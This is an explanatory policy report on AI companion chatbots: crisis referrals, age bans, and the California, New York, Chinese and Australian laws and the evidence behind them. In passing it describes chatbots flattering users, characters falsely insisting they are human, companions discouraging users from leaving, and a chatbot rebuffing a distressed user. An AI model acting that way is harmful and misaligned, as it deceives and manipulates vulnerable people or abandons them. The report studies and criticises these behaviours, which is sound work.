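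A refusal can also do harm. One user quoted by Maurich Novelli and colleagues said that being rejected by an AI after showing strong emotion felt like losing "your last chance to talk to people". A company might record that conversation as a success because the chatbot said nothing dangerous.

### When there is nobody to tell

A chatbot that detects a crisis will often give a hotline number and advise the user to talk to someone they trust. This is reasonable advice for most people, but someone whose family has rejected them, or who has no friends, may take it as a reminder that they have no one they trust.

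Alerting someone else can be worse. If a company contacts the parents of a closeted teenager, they may ask to see the conversation and learn why their child is distressed. An undocumented immigrant may fear that a police visit will end in deportation, and an autistic person in distress may not respond to instructions as officers expect.

False alarms would also be common, as in OpenAI's search for emotional dependence, because few users are in immediate danger at any one time. In a hypothetical case where one user in 1,000 is in immediate danger, if a detector caught 90% of those users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, about 92% of its alerts would be false. Automatic alerts to parents would then expose many teenagers for each one they protected.

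An alert may still save someone who is about to attempt suicide and won't accept help. Companies could reserve alerts for those cases, have a trained person check each one first, and tell users about the policy before they confide anything. They could also let users name an emergency contact while they are well. For a teenager, this might be an aunt or a school counsellor rather than a parent.

Most people who mention suicidal thoughts need a handover to a human rather than an alert. Some American states require companion companies to refer such users to crisis services, but a phone number is only the beginning of a good referral. Imagine a 16-year-old who hasn't come out and tells a companion late at night that they are thinking about suicide. The companion should:

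- ask directly whether they are in immediate danger, and whether anyone at home is safe to tell;
- suggest a service they can text, since their parents might overhear a call, and explain whether its staff may contact parents or the police;
- help them write the first message, or pass on a short summary that they have approved, with nothing about their sexuality unless they want it there;
- keep talking until a person answers, try another service if nobody does, and ask the next day how it went.

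Other users would need other details. A deaf person may need text or sign language, and an immigrant may need to know whether a service asks for identification. A companion that remembers past conversations could learn much of this beforehand, but a leak of that information would be dangerous.

The design above is only a proposal. A company could test it by randomly assigning users who disclose suicidal thoughts to either its current referral message or the fuller handover, with emergency help available to everyone. It would then measure how many reached a person within a day and how they felt a week later. Counting how often the chatbot displayed a hotline number would not measure either outcome.

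### Who loses from an age bar

Barring minors from AI companions can be justified even if the exact risk is unknown. A panel convened by the National Academy of Medicine warned that adolescents are especially vulnerable to simulated relationships, and that constant praise and one-sided advice can make it harder for them to learn skills they will need as adults. Most teenagers have other people to talk to. If a companion gives them little they couldn't get elsewhere, even a small risk of serious harm is a good reason to keep them away from it.

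That reasoning is weaker for a teenager with no other confidant. In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat (2025) surveyed 344 Character.AI users and described addictive use and emotional substitution, but also argued that such platforms let people explore their identities. A teenager who can't safely do this at home or at school may lose more from the ban than a popular classmate would. They may also be more attached to the companion, which would make losing it harder. Lawyers for families suing Character.AI told Fortune that they worried about the psychological effects of suddenly cutting off dependent young users, even though their clients blamed the app for serious harm.

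An exception to age limits for children with parental consent would not help teenagers with hostile parents, who could not ask for that consent. Strict age checks create a similar problem if they require a document that a parent keeps or leave a record that a parent can find.

A better compromise would be to phase out minors' open-ended relationships with companions, as companies should when they retire a model. Companies could immediately stop minors from starting new ones, since this would not take a confidant away from anyone. Minors who already have them would get a fixed end date, with shorter daily limits as it approached and help moving to support from people.

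Teenagers barred from AI companions should still be able to ask a chatbot about depression, sexuality or abuse and get a factual answer and a way to reach human help. Maurich Novelli and colleagues favour this kind of limited use, in which AI supports human care without posing as a friend. Such a chatbot wouldn't replace a companion for a teenager who wants someone to talk to at night, so the ban is much easier to defend where a youth service or crisis line answers at that hour.

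## Laws on companion chatbots and tests of the features they require

In October 2025, California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chats for minors. Within a year, California had replaced part of the law, and New York and China also had rules on companion chatbots in force. These laws mostly require warnings, time limits and crisis referrals. Many of the requirements are based on guesses about how people will react, some of which look doubtful for people who have nobody else to talk to.

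### Which chatbots SB 243 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The definition applies regardless of how the maker markets the system.

The law exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion. An ordinary smart speaker is therefore probably exempt, but ElliQ probably isn't, because it remembers what people tell it and starts conversations. ChatGPT seems to be covered too, because people don't use it only for productivity. But the Future of Privacy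 Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots, because the definition depends on subjective judgements such as when repeated contact becomes "sustained".

### What SB 243 requires

The law requires a company to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Most people who download a companion app know what it is, so the company does not have to notify many adults. The law also does not stop a character from insisting that it is human after the notice has appeared. Characters' claims to be human were one of Megan Garcia's complaints about Character.AI.

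Users the company knows are minors get more protection. The company must always tell them that they are talking to AI. If a conversation continues for three hours, it must remind them to take a break and repeat that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. These protections are weakened by applying only to known minors, because a company that never checks ages will know of few.

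The crisis rules protect users of any age, which makes them the most useful part of the law for an isolated adult. A company can't offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service, but it can do this by displaying a phone number.

Starting in July 2027, each company must report annually how many times it referred users to a crisis service, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the figures. These will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that many users are suicidal or that the software mistakes harmless text, such as song lyrics, for a sign of suicide risk. Companies do not have to find out whether users contacted the service.

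Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Recovering the fees matters for people with little money, because a lawyer may otherwise refuse a case worth $1,000. But users still have to show that the violation injured them, which would be difficult for a missing break reminder.

### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California replaced the rules for minors with a much stricter law, SB 1119. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. An earlier version passed the state Senate by 39 votes to none, according to *SB 1119* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported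 it too.

Companies can no longer avoid the rules by not knowing which users are children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that they must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets defaults that will apply to children from July 2027. The chatbot can't draw on earlier conversations or send push notifications, and a child can use it for only one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child excessively, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

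The old protections may lapse in 2027, six months before the new ones begin. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, and the section that deletes the old protections doesn't set a later date.

The law is better for closeted teenagers than a ban on using chatbots without parental consent, because they can use one within the default limits without telling their parents. The rules on alerting parents are more worrying. When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the company can either connect the child directly to a crisis line or notify a parent whose account is linked, unless notifying the parent could put the child in serious danger. This is less strict than Lecher's report that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat.

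However, a separate section requires a company that knows a child has seriously harmed themselves to notify a parent if practicable. This section makes no exception for dangerous homes. The company must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, and the law preserves parents' existing right to request their child's data. A teenager who told the chatbot they were gay when explaining their distress could be outed this way.

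### New York and China

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind adults as well as children that they aren't communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), users must be told when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if it continues. The law also requires a crisis protocol. Users can't sue, but Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund.

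China's rules go furthest on emotional dependence. The government published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies must not induce dependence, damage users' real relationships, or design a service to replace real social contact. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must remind them that they are talking to AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, tell them how long they have been talking. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must stop promptly. Minors can't have virtual partners or virtual family members.

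Chinese users also get protections that Americans mostly lack. They can copy and delete their chat history, and a company needs separate consent before it trains a model on their sensitive information. Companies must also collect details of a guardian or emergency contact and notify that person if the user's life is in danger. But an isolated user, like the woman near Albany who had only her landlord, may have nobody to name.

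| Law | Reminders and limits | If a user is suicidal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Known minors: every 3 hours | Referral to a crisis service | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California, Adam's Law (from July 2027) | Children: periodic reminders; by default, 1 hour per session and 2 hours a day | Crisis line; in an imminent crisis, a direct connection or a notice to a parent | Public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm can sue |
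| New York | Everyone: at the start and every 3 hours | Referral to a crisis service | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| China | Users showing signs of dependence: every 2 hours | Company intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Fines of about $1,500 to $30,000; regulators can stop the service |

Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes in 2025 that require companion chatbots to use age checks to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children. The codes focus more on this content than on how attached children become to the chatbots.

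### Bills in Congress and the states

Several federal bills would regulate chatbots, but the two houses of Congress disagree. The House passed a package of children's online safety measures on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

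Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff have introduced another bill, which responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill by Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would ban romantic interactions between chatbots and children, as reported in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Because all of these bills are mainly about children, they would do little for lonely adults if passed.

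States have moved faster. By August 2026, state lawmakers had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). In June, New York's legislature passed one of the strictest, Tech Times reported in *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) would ban certain chatbot features for minors, rather than whole chatbots, starting in January 2027. A chatbot couldn't flatter a minor, imply that it had a personal relationship with them, ask about their feelings unprompted, or use anything personal they had told it in an earlier session. These limits might well reduce attachment, but they would also stop a chatbot from asking a suicidal teenager the next day whether they had reached a crisis line. The bill makes no exception for safety, whereas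 Adam's Law lets a chatbot remember what it needs to keep a child safe.

### Do reminders help?

The New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* for reminding users that they are talking to AI. He says that people know this but start to react as if the chatbot were human, and that an interruption can stop an attachment from developing. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may instead hurt isolated users. Someone who talks to a companion because nobody else will listen has little need to be told that it isn't a person, and hearing it during a painful conversation may make them feel more alone.

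Existing experiments give some indirect support to this worry, because people valued chatbots even when they knew they were artificial. In the 15-minute experiment, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot still became less lonely. In the month-long ChatGPT experiment, participants knew this too and still came to prefer confiding in AI.

Reminding users that a companion is an AI may make its replies less comforting, though. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), which found that AI replies could help people feel heard, but less so when the replies were labelled as AI. A reminder might therefore take away some of the comfort without preventing the attachment. This evidence is only suggestive, because a label on a single reply is different from a pop-up three hours into a conversation with a companion someone has known for a year.

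Reminders make more sense for users who believe, or half believe, that a character is human, because the notice corrects a mistake. SB 243's rule for adults comes closer to targeting this group than New York's does, because it applies only where a chatbot could mislead someone. But its standard is what a reasonable person would believe, which may leave out the people who are easiest to mislead.

The three-hour interval is also too long for most people to see a reminder. In the ChatGPT experiment, nobody averaged more than 28 minutes a day, and ElliQ's users in New York averaged 23. Even someone who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every evening may never see a three-hour reminder. New York's notice at the start of the day reaches everyone, but people may soon stop reading it.

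A company could test these reminders by randomly assigning consenting adults to see no reminder, New York's reminder, or a message suggesting a particular person or group to contact. After three months, it would measure their loneliness and contact with other people. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups would take about 1,570 people in each (2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)²), which a company with millions of users could easily recruit. It should include enough people with no confidants to analyse them separately. Until someone runs this trial, New York could at least let companies postpone a reminder while a user is describing suicidal thoughts.

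### Time limits and easy exits

The evidence for time limits is also indirect. Zhao and colleagues tested a two-week break from AI, and their results suggest that using it less can help. But the participants stopped completely, so the experiment did not test a daily limit, such as one hour of conversation with a companion.

Hours of use are also a poor measure of what worries lawmakers, since the survey by Chen and colleagues found little connection between them and the strength of someone's bond with AI. A two-hour limit would affect a teenager who enjoys long role-playing games with a chatbot, but not one who confides in it for 20 minutes every night and in nobody else.

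Adam's Law is also easy to get around. The daily limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a child who reaches it can open another company's app. The law also sets no minimum break between one-hour sessions. These gaps may help someone in distress, who could feel rejected yet again if a chatbot cut them off while they were confiding in it.

Evidence is stronger for rules that make it easy to leave. China requires chatbots to stop promptly when a user wants to leave, which addresses a problem that De Freitas and colleagues measured in their goodbye experiments. Adam's Law partly covers this for children by requiring measures to prevent chatbots from discouraging breaks. Neither SB 243 nor New York's companion law protects American adults in this way, although general consumer law might apply.

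### What the evidence favours but the laws leave out

None of these laws requires a companion to introduce users to other people, although the UBC experiment with first-year students suggests that this may be the most promising feature. Shi and colleagues propose that chatbots regularly encourage users to share their concerns with a friend, relative or professional. That might help most people, but someone who has none of these people to turn to needs an introduction, such as a place in a moderated group or a call from a volunteer. A company would have to check the group or volunteer service first and get the user's permission before passing on anything they had said.

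American law also does little to protect adults from flattery, even though Ibrahim and colleagues found that it affects people's satisfaction with human contact. China forbids companies to cater excessively to users of any age, and Adam's Law restricts flattery of children. A limit for adults would be harder to enforce, because regulators would have to decide when warmth becomes sycophancy. They could begin by requiring companies to publish results from a standard test in which users propose something harmful or claim something plainly false.

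Shi and colleagues would also require independent audits of whether people who rely heavily on AI for emotional support see less of other people. This is a better measure than the number of crisis notices, but an audit based on correlations would have the same weakness as the surveys. Companies already test new features on randomly chosen users. A law could require them to measure human contact in some of those tests and publish the results.

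Shi and colleagues' proposal to limit chatbots' memory in emotional conversations is less clearly a good idea. Memory probably strengthens attachment, but without it, a teenager with a violent father would have to mention the violence in every conversation, and the chatbot might give dangerous advice if they forgot.

### Australia's under-16 social media ban

Australia is an early test of whether online age limits work. Since December 2025, it has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the ban and three months after it began. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Daily use fell slightly among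 14- and 15-year-olds but stayed about the same among younger children.

About two thirds of the participants had encountered an age check, which often asked only for their age or a photo. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports a somewhat larger effect on account ownership, which fell from 52% to 42%. Some children seem to have kept watching after losing their accounts.

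These averages can't show what happened to LGBTQ, disabled or rural teenagers. If a tenth of the 408 participants were LGBTQ, for example, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting an average change among those 41 or so teenagers of about 0.44 standard deviations of the individual changes (2.8 ÷ √41), and could easily miss a smaller one. The ban may also affect isolated teenagers more than others, because those without friends can't borrow a friend's account. Teenagers whose parents monitor their phones are also probably more likely to lose access than those whose parents helped them set up fake accounts.

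The ban could also lead teenagers to talk to chatbots instead of other people. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change so far in children's use of AI chatbots. But most children stayed on social media, so few had lost anything that a chatbot might replace. Their chatbot use could change if Australia enforces the ban more strictly.

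On the day he signed Adam's Law, California's governor also signed a law requiring social media companies either to remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for under-16s or to bar them from their platforms. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the law because it could become a complete ban and cut young people off from essential information. Under such a ban, a gay 15-year-old in a small town could lose contact with other gay teenagers they had met online but still have two hours a day with a chatbot.

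### What general assistants escape

Lawmakers often write these rules with apps like Replika and Character.AI in mind. But Shi and colleagues cite company reports that about 3% of conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. If 3% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users had such a conversation in a given week, that would be 24 million people, more than Character.AI's 21 million accounts.

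Whether these people have any protection depends on small differences in wording. California exempts bots that people use *only* for purposes such as productivity. New York exempts systems that people use *primarily* for efficiency, research or technical help, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Most participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that New York's companion law doesn't apply to it. A similar argument may be possible in China, where the rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction.

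An exempt company can offer crisis referrals voluntarily, as OpenAI does, but could later weaken them without breaking the companion law. Users can also turn an assistant into a companion by giving it a name and a personality, so strict rules for companion apps may just move people to assistants. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to get states to write rules that exempt some of their key products.

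A broader definition avoids this problem but creates others. New York's 2026 bill would cover almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers, including one a child uses for homework. Shi and colleagues propose that assistants tell users when a conversation changes from a task to emotional support. Companies would then have to monitor conversations for emotion, and a user who had just admitted to being lonely might take the notice as a hint to stop. A simpler approach would apply a few basic duties, such as crisis referrals and easy exits, to every general chatbot and reserve the stricter rules for products that offer a relationship.

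### Age bars, safer design or human services

The best argument for an age bar is that it doesn't depend on a company getting every conversation right. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, describes research suggesting that children may benefit from starting social media later, though parents and schools may matter just as much. The Australian results after three months are consistent with this, because a ban might have little effect on 15-year-olds who already have accounts but more on children who are now nine and haven't formed the habit. However, an age bar does nothing for isolated adults, and it takes away the only confidant some teenagers have.

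Safer design can protect adults too, without requiring anyone to prove their age. Ambrose favours targeted safeguards and better parental controls over bans, partly to avoid cutting children off from useful tools. Parental controls won't help a teenager whose problems come from their parents, but limits on flattery and on manipulating users who say goodbye would.

Safeguards that suit children can be harsh on excluded adults. Under Adam's Law, a company can skip age checks if it gives everyone the child settings. A housebound 60-year-old on such a service would lose their companion's memory and be limited to two hours a day, unless the company knew for certain that they were an adult. Someone without identity documents might be unable to prove their age. New York's 2026 bill handles this better because it would require companies to offer at least one age check that either needs no government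 ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

Human services have the strongest claim because they are the only policy here that gives an excluded person another person to talk to. They are also the hardest to expand, since they need trained staff at the hours when desperate users are awake. New York's suicide prevention fund is a small start. If one company paid the maximum penalty for a year, the fund would receive about $5.5 million, enough to give between 4,200 and 10,600 people regular phone calls at the cost estimated earlier for older people living alone. But the fund receives money only when companies break the law. A small levy on companion subscriptions would be more reliable, and would raise more money as companions became more popular.
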